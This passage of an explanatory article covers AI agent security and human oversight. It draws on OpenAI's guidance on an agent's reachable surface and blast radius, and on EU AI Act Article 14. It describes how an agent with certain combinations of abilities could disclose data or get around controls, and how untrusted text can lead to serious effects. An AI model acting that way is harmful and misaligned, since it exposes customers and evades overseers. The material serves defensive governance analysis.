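OpenAI's guide for security officers recommends much of this. It separates an agent's "reachable surface", the data, systems, actions and destinations available to it, from its "effective blast radius", the harm still possible once the controls are working. In the original documentation example, both include the billing password, because nothing stops the agent from reaching it. If the database rejected the runner's connections, the agent could still reach the password, but the payment records would fall outside the blast radius. The worst the agent could then do is replace the website, rather than alter those records.

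The guide also tells companies to test combinations of abilities. An agent that can read sensitive data and send messages outside the company can disclose the data, and one with a command line and an unrestricted network connection can get around other controls. Such a test might show that the support agent could copy a customer's complaint onto a public page. The test would not lead to the billing password, which requires a role the agent does not hold.

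To find that path, a team would have to follow OpenAI's broader advice to trace the route from untrusted text to a serious effect and identify what independently limits it. The guide gives no procedure for finding all such routes, and it suggests starting with separate components because they are easier to model. The five people who approved the support agent's path each looked at a separate component, and reachability analysis could connect those components.

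OpenAI's guide recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different environment. A team that watched only the agent's own settings would not notice if somebody later added the billing password to the store. OpenAI sells agents, and its guide reports no tests of how well the advice works.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A support agent that corrects help pages would probably not qualify, though an agent that screens job applicants could have the same kind of indirect reach.

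The requirements do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the first date from 2 August 2026.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

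The proposed division falls between having a person approve every action and asking for consent only at the start. Owners decide on a few consequential paths and can later withdraw access. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of the article "while defeating its purpose". Surapani and colleagues argue that a consent screen at the start is not enough either, because overseers must be able to intervene during the work.

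Indirect reach makes two of the requirements hard to meet. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the article for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically possible. A stop button on the support agent would not stop a build that the runner had already started, because the runner works under its own role. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave credentials valid elsewhere, so a company needs separate ways to stop the work and revoke access.

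Understanding the system's capacities is also difficult, because an agent's provider does not know what a customer's runner can read. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. Companies that use the systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

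Without that support, an overseer may become what the legal scholar Fink calls a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites this as a tension within Article 14. The head of support would be in that position if the company recorded their approval as human oversight but never told them the runner existed.
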